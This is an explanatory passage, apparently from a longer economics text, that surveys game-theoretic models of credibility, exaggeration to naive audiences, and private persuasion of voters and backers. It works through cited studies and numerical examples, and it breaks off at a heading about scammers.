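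A receiver who deals with the same sender repeatedly can compare the sender's past messages with what happened. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled somebody who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. That person can demonstrate reliability only through their actions, for example by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. Reputation therefore gives senders a reason to be accurate even without a binding contract. A dishonest sender can also build a good reputation and later exploit it, and Sobel describes the situations in which doing so benefits the sender.

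The following numbers, which are not Sobel's, show what a good record can prove. Let *p* be 0.3 and *h* be 0.5. A receiver who meets the sender once will not act on "1", because its belief afterwards is only 0.46. Now suppose that there was an earlier round in which the state was 0 and the sender truthfully said so. If a dishonest sender would have done the same with probability *q*, the receiver should now believe that the sender is honest with probability

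*h* / [*h* + (1 − *h*)*q*]

If *q* is 1, a good record is uninformative and the belief in honesty stays at 0.5. The belief reaches the necessary 4/7 only if *q* is at most 0.75, so a good record persuades this receiver only if at least a quarter of dishonest senders would have lied by now. Dishonest senders cannot all wait for a better opportunity, because receivers would then ignore good records and senders would have no reason to keep one.

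A dishonest sender is more willing to tell the truth today if it can gain more by lying later, so its truthfulness today is weaker evidence of honesty. For example, a financial adviser who has handled small sums honestly has shown little about how he would handle a large one.

### When more messages do not help

Cheng and Hsiaw (2023), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, show that a receiver may fail to learn the truth even after infinitely many messages. In their model, the sender doesn't know the state but receives a long series of private signals about it, each correct with a known probability, say 75%. After each signal, the sender sends a public message, "0" or "1". Receivers act only at the end. They are rational, but they don't know the state or the sender's type. A good sender wants them to choose correctly, a single-minded sender wants them to choose 1 whatever the state, and a malevolent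 sender wants them to choose wrongly.

A good sender passes on its signals truthfully, so in the long run 75% of its messages are "1" in state 1 and 25% are "1" in state 0. A single-minded sender ignores its signals and says "1" at random 75% of the time. Receivers who see 75% ones can rule out only a good sender in state 0. Their belief in state 1 is then *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)], where *h* is now the probability of a good sender. With the earlier numbers, this is again 0.571, so receivers learn exactly as much from infinitely many messages as from one promise by the mayoral candidate. Cheng and Hsiaw call this a mimicking equilibrium and think it fits doctors who take payments from drug companies and prescribe expensive branded drugs while claiming to act in their patients' interest.

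A malevolent sender reverses every signal instead. Receivers who see 75% ones then know that either the state is 1 and the sender is good, or the state is 0 and the sender is malevolent. Suppose two investors both start with a belief of 0.4 in state 1, but one thinks the adviser is good with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. After the same infinite series of messages, 75% of them ones, the first believes in state 1 with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.14. No further message from this adviser will bring them together. Receivers can disagree permanently only if they start with different beliefs about the sender or the state, but even receivers who start with the same beliefs can fail to learn the truth.

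Cheng and Hsiaw also let receivers pay to learn the true state after hearing the messages. Suppose a receiver loses 1 by choosing the wrong action. A receiver with a belief of 0.571 would be wrong 43% of the time if it chose action 1, so it checks if checking costs less than 0.43. A receiver with a belief of 0.95 checks only if the cost is below 0.05. If checking costs 0.1, the most trusting receivers don't check.

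Optional fact-checking doesn't make a sender honest if the sender always wants receivers to choose 1. When the state is 0, nobody would choose 1 if the sender admitted it, but a false claim that the state is 1 still persuades the receivers who don't check. Checking helps some receivers, but others spend resources confirming a choice they would have made anyway, so receivers overall may be better or worse off. Adding a second source whose honesty is unknown doesn't remove the sender's incentive to lie either.

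Reputation can work better. A single-minded or malevolent sender will tell the truth if it cares how many people will think it good once the state is known, and cares little enough about what receivers do. But for some senders, the threat to their reputation is large enough to rule out doublespeak yet too small to make honesty worthwhile. Only babbling is then left, which may be worse for receivers than doublespeak.

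Limiting the number of messages can also help. If a malevolent sender is allowed only one message and its single signal happens to be wrong, it will reverse the signal and tell the truth by accident. A policymaker who distrusts the sender may therefore prefer one message to infinitely many. In an earlier version, Cheng and Hsiaw (2022) note that receivers may be worse off with doublespeak than if they ignored the sender. This can happen only if they trusted the sender too much at the start, since extra information cannot hurt a rational receiver on average if its initial beliefs are right.

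### A reputation that one audience awards

In the models above, all receivers see the same messages. A sender might instead have two audiences, neither of which sees what it tells the other, and only the first of which will find out whether it was told the truth. The sender can then mislead the second audience while keeping the first's trust for as long as it likes, so it no longer has to choose between keeping its reputation and exploiting it.

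The second audience may still hear that the sender has an excellent record with the first. Members who understand the situation should ignore that record. A dishonest sender would have told the first audience the truth anyway, so *q* is 1 in the formula for reputation, and their belief in the sender's honesty stays at *h*. But members who assume that the sender treats everyone alike will take the record as evidence of honesty. The sender is then manipulating them in the sense used here, because its messages work only if they don't know that others hear something different.

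Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, looked for this pattern among stock analysts, who publish recommendations and also talk privately to fund managers. They suggest that an analyst may publicly recommend both very good stocks and rather poor ones, then tell connected fund managers which are which. The managers can then buy the good stocks and sell the poor ones before prices reflect what the analyst knows.

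Hirshleifer and colleagues couldn't observe the private conversations, so they looked for cases in which an analyst published a positive recommendation and a connected manager sold the stock. A manager might sell for other reasons, so the researchers also used votes from a Chinese competition for "star analysts". Managers were more likely to vote for an analyst if they had sold stocks that the analyst publicly recommended. The recommended stocks that the voting managers bought also did better than those they sold. This evidence is indirect, but it is what one would expect if managers were rewarding analysts for better information. A small investor who follows a star analyst may therefore be relying on votes from people who received different advice.

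Analysts can also publicly send different messages to different audiences. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, compared analysts' recommendations with their earnings forecasts. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic should be too positive in both. Many instead published overly positive recommendations with less optimistic forecasts, which suggests that the difference was deliberate. According to a summary by the CFA Institute (2014), a professional body for investment analysts, the two have different audiences, and recommendations are likely to have more influence on small investors. Pressure from investment banking and an analyst's past distortion both predicted further distortion.

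According to *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, analysts who use this strategy make less accurate forecasts and are less likely to move to one of the ten largest brokerages or be nominated as an "All-Star" analyst. But they are more likely to stay at their firm or avoid moving down to a smaller one. These analysts lost standing, whereas the Chinese analysts seem to have gained votes by favouring managers over the public. One possible reason for this difference is that anybody can compare a published recommendation with a published forecast, but small investors never see a private tip.

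### Receivers who believe what they hear

The small investors in these examples may not be doing any of the calculations above. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, used New York Stock Exchange trading data to study how investors responded to analysts' recommendations. These tend to be too positive, particularly when the analyst's firm has helped to sell the stock. Large traders did not react unusually to "buy" and sold after "hold", as they should if they thought analysts exaggerated. Small traders did not adjust for the bias.

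Ottaviani and Squintani added naive receivers to Crawford and Sobel's model to work out what a sender should say when it knows they are in its audience. The sender's bias is still *b*, but the state, here called *x*, has no upper limit for now. A share *a* of receivers is naive and does whatever the message says. The rest are sophisticated: they know *b* and *a* and understand the sender's strategy. The sender doesn't know who is naive, so it sends everyone the same message.

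Suppose that the sender always reports *x* + *k*. Sophisticated receivers subtract *k* and choose *x*, which is *b* too low for the sender. Naive receivers choose *x* + *k*, which is *k* − *b* too high for it. If the sender raises its message slightly, both groups choose a higher action. With squared losses, its gain from the sophisticated group is proportional to (1 − *a*)*b*, and its loss from the naive group is proportional to *a*(*k* − *b*). In equilibrium it cannot gain by changing the message, so these must be equal:

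(1 − *a*)*b* = *a*(*k* − *b*), and so *k* = *b*/*a*

The sender therefore reports *x* + *b*/*a*. With a bias of 1, this gives:

| Naive share | Exaggeration | Naive receivers choose | Sophisticated receivers choose | Average action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | *x* + 2 | *x* | *x* + 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | *x* + 10 | *x* | *x* + 1 |

The sender exaggerates more when fewer receivers are naive, because their overreaction then does the sender less harm. The average action stays at *x* + *b*, so the bias raises it, which cannot happen when all receivers are rational. Sophisticated receivers learn the exact state, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's model they would learn only which rough category it falls in. They can learn it exactly because the presence of naive receivers makes exaggeration harmful to the sender.

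*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) also considers a sender who cares only about the average action, such as an analyst who wants to move a stock's price. This sender needs the naive receivers to raise the average by *b*, so *ak* = *b* and the exaggeration is again *b*/*a*. The sender gets the average it wants whatever the proportion of naive receivers. The paper also allows for receivers who discount the message too little, as well as those who believe all of it.

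They use the model to explain why governments might require banks to separate their research from their investment banking. If all investors were sophisticated, a bank's bias would only make its research less credible, so the bank would want to remove the bias without being required to. But if some investors are naive, the bank may prefer to keep deceiving them.

The model also has equilibria like Crawford and Sobel's, in which the sender describes the state only in rough categories. Ottaviani and Squintani show that these equilibria survive when the share of naive receivers is small, but find them less plausible because they require sophisticated receivers who hear an unexpectedly low message to conclude that the state is higher than they thought.

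### What people do in experiments

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003, published in 2006), Cai and Wang tested Crawford and Sobel's model on students at UCLA. A computer drew a secret number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender, who then named one of these five to the receiver as the number drawn. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. As in the model, both players knew the sender's bias. Each student had a different partner every round, with no repeats.

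The table compares the actual correlations with those predicted for the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 between numbers and messages would mean that messages tracked the numbers perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

| Bias | Number and message: predicted, actual | Message and action: predicted, actual | Number and action: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
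| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, a larger bias meant less communication. But with a bias of 1.2 or more, messages contained more information, and receivers relied on them more, than the theory predicts. Cai and Wang call this over-communication. At a bias of 4 the only equilibrium is babbling, so receivers should always choose 5. This would have earned them about 72 points a round on average, but they earned 66. Senders earned 37 instead of the predicted 29, so they gained from the receivers' trust.

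The messages at this bias were still useful to anyone who read them correctly. When senders said "5", for example, the true number averaged 3.25. Some receivers subtracted the bias from what they heard, and others believed every message. Some senders always told the truth, while others named the action they wanted. Cai and Wang could assign about 75% of students to types like these, which differ in how many steps ahead a player thinks. A model that mixed these types fitted the results well once they added some random error. Another model, in which players understand each other but make mistakes when choosing, also fitted fairly well.

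Ottaviani and Squintani point out that their model shares the broad features of Cai and Wang's results: senders exaggerate, messages carry more information than rational theory allows, and the highest messages are the least informative. But the sender in their model is never truthful for its own sake, whereas some of Cai and Wang's senders were. The extra information in Cai and Wang's results therefore came partly from honest senders and partly from the effect of naive receivers.

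Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning over 31 rounds, although participants in Battaglini and Makarov's experiment made fewer mistakes with practice. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, had Taiwanese students play a related game with five states and a simplified one with three. Messages again revealed more than the equilibrium predicts.

### Why warning people can backfire

Teaching naive people that senders exaggerate helps those who learn it, but it can also lead the sender to exaggerate more. In the model without an upper limit, reducing the naive share from 0.5 to 0.3 at a bias of 1 raises the exaggeration from 2 to 3.3. The squared error of each person who is still naive rises from 4 to 11.1. The average squared error over the whole audience, including those who now make no error, rises from 2 to 3.3.

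Education can also reduce what sophisticated people learn if the state has an upper limit. Suppose the state *x* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and no message can exceed 10. With half the audience naive, the sender would like to report *x* + 2, but when *x* is high, that would exceed the limit. So the sender reveals the state only up to some cutoff and reports "10" above it.

At the cut, the sender must be indifferent between reporting *x* + 2 and reporting "10". If it reports *x* + 2, sophisticated receivers choose 1 below its ideal and naive ones choose 1 above it, so its average squared loss is 1. If it reports "10", naive receivers choose 10 and sophisticated ones choose the midpoint between the cut and 10. The average squared loss is then also 1 if the cut is at 7.6, because sophisticated receivers choose 8.8, which is 0.2 above the sender's ideal of 8.6, and naive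 ones overshoot it by 1.4.

With a naive share of 0.3, the same calculation puts the cut at about 6.5, and sophisticated receivers learn the exact state 65% of the time, down from 76%. The smaller naive share makes the sender exaggerate more, so its messages reach the top of the scale at a lower state. When fewer than a quarter of receivers are naive, the sender divides the top range into two or more categories, and the range in which it reveals the exact state keeps shrinking as the naive share falls.

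Receivers as a whole may even do better if all of them are naive than if none are. When everybody is naive, the sender reports *x* + 1 up to the limit, and the average squared error is 0.93. When everybody is sophisticated, this is Crawford and Sobel's game with a bias equal to a tenth of the scale, so the sender can say only "low" or "high" and the error is 3.1. Ottaviani and Squintani prove that all-naive receivers do better whenever the all-naive equilibrium exists, which requires the bias to be small relative to the range of states. Naivety does little harm here because the sender wants nearly the same thing as the receiver, so the result should not be applied to a fraudster. Ottaviani and Squintani suggest removing experts' links to interest groups instead of warning the audience, since a less biased sender reveals more.

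### When the sender can tell who is naive

So far, naive and sophisticated receivers have received the same message. Now suppose the sender can tell them apart and write to each group privately. Some senders do this by getting naive people to identify themselves. Neither Ottaviani and Squintani nor Kartik and colleagues analyse this case, so the results below are derived from their model. We first assume that sophisticated receivers know the sender has separated the groups.

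The sender tells naive receivers *x* + *b*, and they do exactly what it wants. Separation still helps them, because the sender no longer has to exaggerate to a level that sophisticated receivers will discount. The naive receivers' error is therefore *b* instead of *b*/*a*.

The sophisticated receivers are worse off because their group has no naive people to make exaggeration hurt the sender. They are back in Crawford and Sobel's model and hear only rough categories, or nothing useful. Let *V* be their expected squared error after hearing everything the sender can credibly tell them. The sender's loss from each of them is *V* + *b*², compared with *b*² when they knew the exact state.

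Its expected loss per receiver, averaged over both groups, is

one message for everybody: (1 − *a*)*b*²/*a*  separate messages: (1 − *a*)(*V* + *b*²)

so it gains from separating the groups only if

*V* < *b*²(1 − *a*)/*a*

At a bias of 1, *V* has to be below 1 if half the receivers are naive and below 9 if a tenth are. The following values are for *V* = 2.25, which means that sophisticated receivers typically miss the state by about 1.5:

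| Naive share | Messages | Error of naive receivers | Squared error of sophisticated receivers | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | same for all | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | separate | 1 | 2.25 | 1.63 |
| 0.1 | same for all | 10 | 0 | 9.00 |
| 0.1 | separate | 1 | 2.25 | 2.93 |

When half the audience is naive, the sender would rather not know which receivers are naive. Separating them would let it steer the naive group perfectly, but it would lose its credibility with the rest. When only a tenth are naive, a single message to everyone has to be so exaggerated that the sender does better by separating the groups. Separation never helps a sender who cares only about the average action, as in Kartik and colleagues' version, because that sender already gets what it wants with one message.

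The sender does much better if it separates the groups secretly. Suppose that half the receivers are naive, the bias is 1 and the state is 6. Sophisticated receivers think that everybody gets the same message, so they expect an exaggeration of 2 and subtract it. The sender tells naive receivers "7" and sophisticated ones "9", and both groups choose 7, as the sender wants. The sophisticated receivers know the sender's bias and the share of naive receivers, and they do the arithmetic correctly, so their only mistake is about who else got their message.

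## Telling the truth to some and lying to others

In Farrell and Gibbons's model, the candidate's private letters had no effect because voters who knew her aims ignored them. That model assumes she values each group's support separately, but most candidates need only a majority. *Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019) shows that in that case, private messages can sway even rational voters who know exactly what the candidate wants. Salcedo uses the term *excess audience* for the receivers she can reach beyond the number she needs.

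### 51 votes out of 101

Suppose 101 people are voting for mayor and a candidate needs 51 votes. Every voter wants the parking spaces kept (state 1) and votes for her if he thinks this is more likely than not. Each voter initially puts the probability of state 1 at 0.4, so without more information nobody votes for her. She knows the state, wants to win either way, and can write to each voter privately.

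If the state is 1, she writes "1" to all 101 voters. If it is 0, she writes "1" to 51 voters chosen at random and truthfully writes "0" to the other 50.

A voter who gets a "1" knows that it may be a lie. But he was certain to get it in state 1, and had only a 51/101 chance (0.505) of getting it in state 0. By Bayes' rule, his belief in state 1 is now

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.505) = 0.569

so he votes for her. She gets 101 votes in state 1 and 51 votes in state 0, and therefore always wins. No other set of letters could do better for her, so this is an equilibrium even though she has made no binding promise about what she will write.

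The voters are not naive. They know her aims and her strategy, and they do the arithmetic correctly, but none of them knows what she wrote to the others. In state 0, the 51 who got a "1" vote for her, but they would vote against her if they knew that 50 people had got a "0". Her letters are therefore manipulation in the sense used here.

The draw has to be random and secret, so she doesn't need any information about individual voters. If she always lied to the same 51 voters, chosen by a known trait such as living east of the river, they would get a "1" in both states, learn nothing from it and stay at 0.4.

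### How far she can move beliefs

Let *p* be the voters' starting belief in state 1 and *g* the share of them that she needs. The belief after a "1" is then

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*g*]

which is the formula for a sender who may be honest or biased, with *g* in place of the probability of bias. Salcedo proves that no other strategy can guarantee her a higher belief among the share she needs. To be sure of winning in state 0, she has to send the persuasive message to at least a share *g* of the voters. In state 1, she can at most send it to everybody. So the message can be at most 1/*g* times as likely in state 1 as in state 0, and this ratio limits how far a rational voter's belief can rise.

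Voters support her if this belief is above 1/2, which requires *p* to be above *g*/(1 + *g*). With 51 votes out of 101, this threshold is 51/152, or about 0.336, and it approaches 1/3 as the electorate grows. If voters required a belief above *t* instead of 1/2, the condition would be *p*/(1 − *p*) > *gt*/(1 − *t*).

| Share of receivers needed | Belief after "1", from a prior of 0.4 | Lowest prior that works |
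|---|---|---|
| All | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Two thirds | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 51 of 101 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| One quarter | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| One in ten | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| One in a hundred | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A sender who needs to persuade everybody cannot change beliefs at all in this way, but one who needs to persuade only a tiny share of the audience can make that share believe almost anything they didn't already think impossible.

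### Better votes and a worse result

The letters raise each voter's chance of being right from 60% to 69.7%. Without letters, everybody would vote against the candidate, which is correct 60% of the time. With letters, everybody correctly votes for her in state 1, and 50 of the 101 voters correctly vote against her in state 0, so a voter is right with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 50/101.

However, the letters make the election produce the right result less often. With them, she always wins, which is right only in state 1, or 40% of the time. Without them, she would always lose, which is right 60% of the time.

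Both can happen because the letters change when voters make their mistakes. Without letters, all 101 voters are wrong in state 1, although 51 mistakes would have been enough to decide the election. With letters, exactly 51 are wrong in state 0. The average number of wrong votes falls from 40.4 to 30.6, but every wrong vote is now needed to decide the election. A researcher who interviewed voters one at a time would correctly conclude that the letters had improved their judgement.

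Whether the letters make voters better off depends on what the voters care about. In Salcedo's model, each voter cares only about whether his own vote matches the state, so he gains from the letters. A voter who cared about what happens to the parking spaces would be worse off.

### Private letters compared with a binding public rule

The candidate would do much worse in public. With public cheap talk, she would make any winning statement in both states, so voters would learn nothing from it, and at a prior of 0.4 she would never win. If she could commit to a rule in advance, like the prosecutor in Bayesian persuasion, she would always announce "1" in state 1 and announce it two thirds of the time in state 0. Voters who heard "1" would be exactly undecided, and if they then supported her, she would win 80% of the time.

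Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020), in *Persuading Strategic Voters*, worked out the remaining case, a sender who has both private messages and commitment. If she needs *k* of *n* votes, her best chance of winning is (*n* + *k*)*p*/*k*, or 1 if that is smaller. For 51 votes out of 101, the four cases compare as follows:

| What the candidate can use | Chance of winning, prior 0.3 | Chance of winning, prior 0.4 |
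|---|---|---|
| Public messages, no commitment | 0 | 0 |
| Public messages, commitment | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Private messages, no commitment | 0 | 1 |
| Private messages, commitment | 0.89 | 1 |

With a single receiver, cheap talk can never beat Bayesian persuasion. Here, at a prior of 0.4, private cheap talk beats public Bayesian persuasion, and the sender would gain nothing by adding commitment to private talk. At a prior of 0.3, lying to 51 voters every time the state is 0 fails, because it raises their belief that the state is 1 only to 0.46, which is too low to win their votes. With commitment, she could lie to 51 voters in 85% of the cases where the state is 0 and write "0" to everybody in the rest. Without commitment, she wouldn't write "0" to everybody, because she would lose those elections.

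### Why she tells anybody the truth

In state 0, the candidate gains nothing by lying to the other 50 voters, because she already has enough votes. According to Salcedo, this is what makes the candidate credible. Cheap talk can be informative only if the sender is indifferent between the messages it uses, and having a larger audience than it needs creates that indifference.

But indifference gives her only a weak reason to be honest. In state 0 she would win just as surely if she wrote "1" to all 101 voters. If they expected her to do that, they would ignore her letters and she would lose, which is the babbling equilibrium again. She would like them to believe that she tells 50 of them the truth, but none of them can check because they don't see each other's letters.

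Even a small preference for fewer lies or for more votes would determine whether this equilibrium holds. If each lie carries a slight risk of exposure, she strictly prefers to lie to exactly 51 voters, and the equilibrium becomes more secure. If instead each extra vote is worth a little to her, because she wants a clear mandate or fears that some supporters will stay at home, she would write "1" to everybody in both states, and nobody would believe her. Few candidates are indifferent between winning by one vote and winning by fifty, but the second case seems more likely to me than the first only if exposure is rare.

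The result fits better when the sender gains nothing from exceeding the target. One of Salcedo's examples is a coffee shop in a tourist resort that can serve only so many customers, while the rest go to other branches of the same chain. Another is a job-seeker who applies to many firms and needs only one offer. Suppose she writes to 20 firms, each of which initially puts the probability that she is qualified at 0.1. If she isn't, she claims to be in one letter, chosen at random, and admits the truth in the other 19. A firm that reads the claim should believe it with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 0.69. However, a real applicant seems unlikely to tell 19 firms that she is unqualified.

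### A start-up that always gets its money

Salcedo also applies the idea to crowdfunding, where a company receives its backers' pledges only if the total reaches a target. Suppose a founder needs $5,000 and can write to 100 potential backers who have $1,000 each. If the company succeeds, backers get their money back plus 80%, and if it fails, they lose their pledges. Its chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and only the founder knows it. With the cautious preferences Salcedo assumes (logarithmic utility), a backer pledges only if he thinks the chance of success is above 56%. The average is 50%, so without further information nobody pledges.

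If the chance of success is above 0.71, the founder writes "good" to all 100 people. Otherwise he writes it to 16 of them, chosen at random. The average chance of success given a "good" is then also 0.71, and everybody who gets one pledges $357. Sixteen such pledges come to $5,714, so the company gets its money however poor its prospects. The chance of success averages only 0.36 when he writes "good" to 16 people.

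The founder in this example cares only about reaching the target. A founder who could keep and use money raised beyond the target would write "good" to everybody, and the backers would have no reason to believe him.

### Misleading ten people and informing 990

In the models so far, the sender wants the same thing in every state. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender instead wants a higher action when the state is higher, and babbling is the only equilibrium when the bias is 1/4 or more. Salcedo shows that a large enough excess audience makes communication possible at any bias.

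For example, an adviser with a bias of 0.3 talks to 1,000 people but cares only about the ten highest actions. She divides the states into ten equal intervals. If the state is 0.42, she tells 990 people that it is between 0.4 and 0.5. She wants an action of 0.72, so she tells the other ten, chosen at random, that it is between 0.7 and 0.8. Anybody who hears "0.7 to 0.8" knows there is a 99% chance that it is true, and chooses about 0.75. The adviser gets close to the action she wants from the ten, and the other 990 learn the state to within a tenth of the scale. With a larger audience, she could use narrower intervals.

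### Voters who ask when their vote matters

A voter who cares who becomes mayor should think about the cases in which his vote changes the result. Suppose he gets a "1" and expects the others to vote as their letters suggest. In state 1, the candidate has 100 votes without his, so his vote makes no difference. In state 0, she has exactly 50 without his, so his vote decides the election. Since his vote matters only when the letter is a lie, he should vote against her, even though he thinks the letter is probably true.

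Economists call this the *swing voter's curse*. Kerman and colleagues show that it affects the sender's best private scheme under every voting rule except unanimity. The voters in Salcedo's model avoid it only because they don't care about the result.

The candidate can try to avoid the problem by lying to 52 voters instead of 51. She then wins by enough in state 0 that no single voter can change the outcome. The extra lie makes little difference to her prospects. The belief after a "1" falls from 0.569 to 0.564, and the lowest prior at which the strategy works rises from 0.336 to 0.340. In a small committee, an extra lie matters more. With five members, three votes needed and a prior of 1/3, a sender with commitment succeeds 89% of the time if she lies to three members, 75% if she lies to four, and 67% with public messages. Kerman and colleagues prove that when voters must have no reason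 to vote against their beliefs, the sender can do just as well by ensuring that no vote is ever decisive.

This repair is fragile, because a voter who cannot affect the result has no reason to vote for or against the candidate. In the published version, *Persuading Sincere and Strategic Voters*, Kerman, Herings and Karos (2023) note that the sender's best equilibrium has everybody voting for her whatever message they get, but they set it aside as unappealing. Small mistakes also bring the curse back. If each voter marks the wrong box 1% of the time and the sender tells 52 lies, a voter who gets a "1" has a 21% chance of being decisive in state 0 and almost none in state 1.

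Chan, Li and Wang (2015), in *Discriminatory Persuasion*, describe a stronger method. Whatever the state, the sender nearly always recommends her preferred option to more voters than she needs. Occasionally she sends messages that make voters decisive, arranged so that a decisive voter has good reason to follow them. Voters cannot tell which kind of message they have received, so they follow both, and she can bring her chance of success as close to 1 as she likes.

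The mayoral candidate can use the same idea. In state 0 she lies to 52 voters, as before. In state 1 she usually writes "1" to everybody, but 1% of the time she writes "1" to only 51 randomly chosen voters and "0" to the rest. She still always wins, and the belief after a "1" is still 0.563. A vote is now decisive only in state 1, so a voter who considers when his vote matters has a positive reason to support her. If voters sometimes marked the wrong box, she would need to lie to more than 52 of them. She would also risk losing whenever she wrote "1" to only 51, so she would do that only if she had committed to it beforehand.

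### Voters who differ, and votes that cost something

Chan, Li and Wang think this method makes the sender's problem trivial, so they rule it out. They require that a message which persuades more voters also be stronger evidence. A sender with commitment can still gain from private messages if some voters are harder to convince than others.

Suppose three colleagues are deciding whether to hire somebody, and two votes are enough. They start with even odds that the candidate is good. To vote yes, Anna needs to be 67% sure, Ben 75% and Carla 80%, and each considers only the cases where their own vote is decisive. When the search committee makes its recommendation in public, it aims to persuade Anna and Ben. It always recommends a good candidate and recommends a bad one a third of the time. A recommendation therefore leaves Anna and Ben 75% sure, which is just enough for Ben, and the committee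 gets the hire it wants 66.7% of the time.

In private, it can use what it wasted on Anna to win over Carla:

| Colleagues who get a recommendation to hire | Probability if the candidate is good | Probability if the candidate is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 14/18 | 6/18 |
| Ben and Carla | 4/18 | 0 |
| Anna and Carla | 0 | 1/18 |
| Nobody | 0 | 11/18 |

Each colleague who gets a recommendation is now exactly as sure as they need to be, and the committee succeeds 69.4% of the time. The gain is small, and it depends on nobody knowing who else got the recommendation. The gain disappears under unanimity, because there is only one possible winning group and everybody knows who is in it.

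In *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), voters suffer a personal loss if they vote for the sender's option. A voter whose vote never changes the outcome will not accept that loss, so the sender can no longer win by lying to 52 people. She has to make votes decisive at least sometimes. Private messages still give her a better chance than public ones when the size of the loss differs between voters. Those who lose less are more likely to support her option when it is the wrong choice. But according to the working paper (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), she cannot be certain of success if no voter would choose her option when deciding alone and without persuasion. At a prior of 0.4, none of the 101 voters would, so if voting for the candidate carried even a small personal loss, she would no longer be certain to win.

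Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, study large elections in which voters have different preferences and information of their own. They find that a sender who adds to this information can reverse the result that fully informed voters would choose, partly by changing what voters infer from casting the decisive vote.

Real voters may not reason this far. The students in Battaglini and Makarov's experiment played a much simpler game and still often made mistakes when they had to consider the sender's dealings with a second receiver. Voters who don't ask themselves when their vote matters behave like Salcedo's voters, and 51 lies are then enough for the candidate.

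### When private messages beat a public one

*Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019) asks what a sender with commitment gains by talking to receivers separately, whether or not the goal is to win a majority. *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko and Barman, 2016) sets out the model, which has two states and receivers who each decide whether to adopt a product. Each receiver wants to adopt it in state 1 but not in state 0, and doesn't care what the others do. The sender's payoff depends on who adopts.

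In state 1, the sender does best to recommend the product to everybody. In state 0, if she recommends it to a receiver with more than a certain probability, he will stop following her advice. For receivers who adopt whenever state 1 is at least as likely as state 0, this limit is *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the prior probability of state 1. At a prior of 0.4, the limit is 2/3. The same limit applies to public and private messages. The sender's only remaining choice is which receivers to lie to at the same time.

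With three such receivers, she can tell an average of two lies in state 0. In public, she has to lie to all three two thirds of the time and to nobody otherwise. In private, she can lie to exactly two every time, choosing them at random. Which is better depends on what one, two and three adopters are worth to her:

| Sender's payoff | One adopter | Two | Three | Average in state 0, public | Average in state 0, lying to two |
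|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adopter adds less than the last | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Each adds the same | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Each adds more than the last | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Majority needed | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Unanimity needed | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

In the model, when receivers are alike and only the number persuaded matters, private messages help the sender if persuading part of the audience brings her more than that part's proportional share of the full payoff. Under majority rule with 101 voters, persuading 51 of them, just over half, brings her the entire payoff. If the vote must be unanimous, persuading even 100 brings her nothing, so she does no better with private messages than with public ones.

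The sender has to coordinate her lies as well as tell them privately. In an example from Kerman and colleagues, a government wants at least two of three committee members to approve a ban on cars, and the members initially think there is a 30% chance that the ban would be beneficial. With a public report, the government succeeds 60% of the time. If it sends each member a separate study, with errors independent of the others, it succeeds only 58% of the time, because it sometimes misleads one member, which is too few, or all three, which is more than it needs. If it arranges to mislead either exactly two members or none, it succeeds 75% of the time.

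### Finding the best set of lies

With 101 voters, the sender could lie to any of about 2.5 × 10³⁰ groups, too many to compare one by one. Babichenko and Barman show that if her payoff depends only on how many receivers adopt, an algorithm can find the best private scheme in a time that grows moderately with the number of receivers, even when some are harder to persuade than others.

The problem is harder when the sender's payoff depends on which receivers adopt, as when some customers influence their friends. Babichenko and Barman consider payoffs with diminishing returns, where a receiver adds less when more others have adopted. For these payoffs, an efficient algorithm can guarantee at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible payoff. Guaranteeing a larger fraction is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists know of no efficient method and doubt that one exists.

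Public messages can be harder to design than private ones. Xu (2019), in *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities*, reports that when there are many possible states and the sender wants as many adopters as possible, guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best public payoff is NP-hard. In private, the sender could plan for each receiver separately, but a public message has to suit all of them at once. Xu finds an efficient method when the number of states is small and fixed.

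Xu also suggests why a sender might still use public messages even though private ones generally give the sender a higher payoff. Receivers may pass on what they hear, unequal treatment may seem unfair, and writing separately to a large electorate may cost too much. This cost matters less on social media, where, as Salcedo points out, politicians can personalise adverts cheaply.

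## Finding the recipients who will believe

The candidate who needed 51 votes could choose her voters at random, because any voter who got her letter would believe it. Most people who get a fraudster's email don't believe it, so he has to find the few who will, and he can't identify them from a list of addresses. He can write something that only those people are likely to answer. Or he can send different predictions to different people, and keep writing only to those who got correct ones.

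### Why a scammer may want fewer replies

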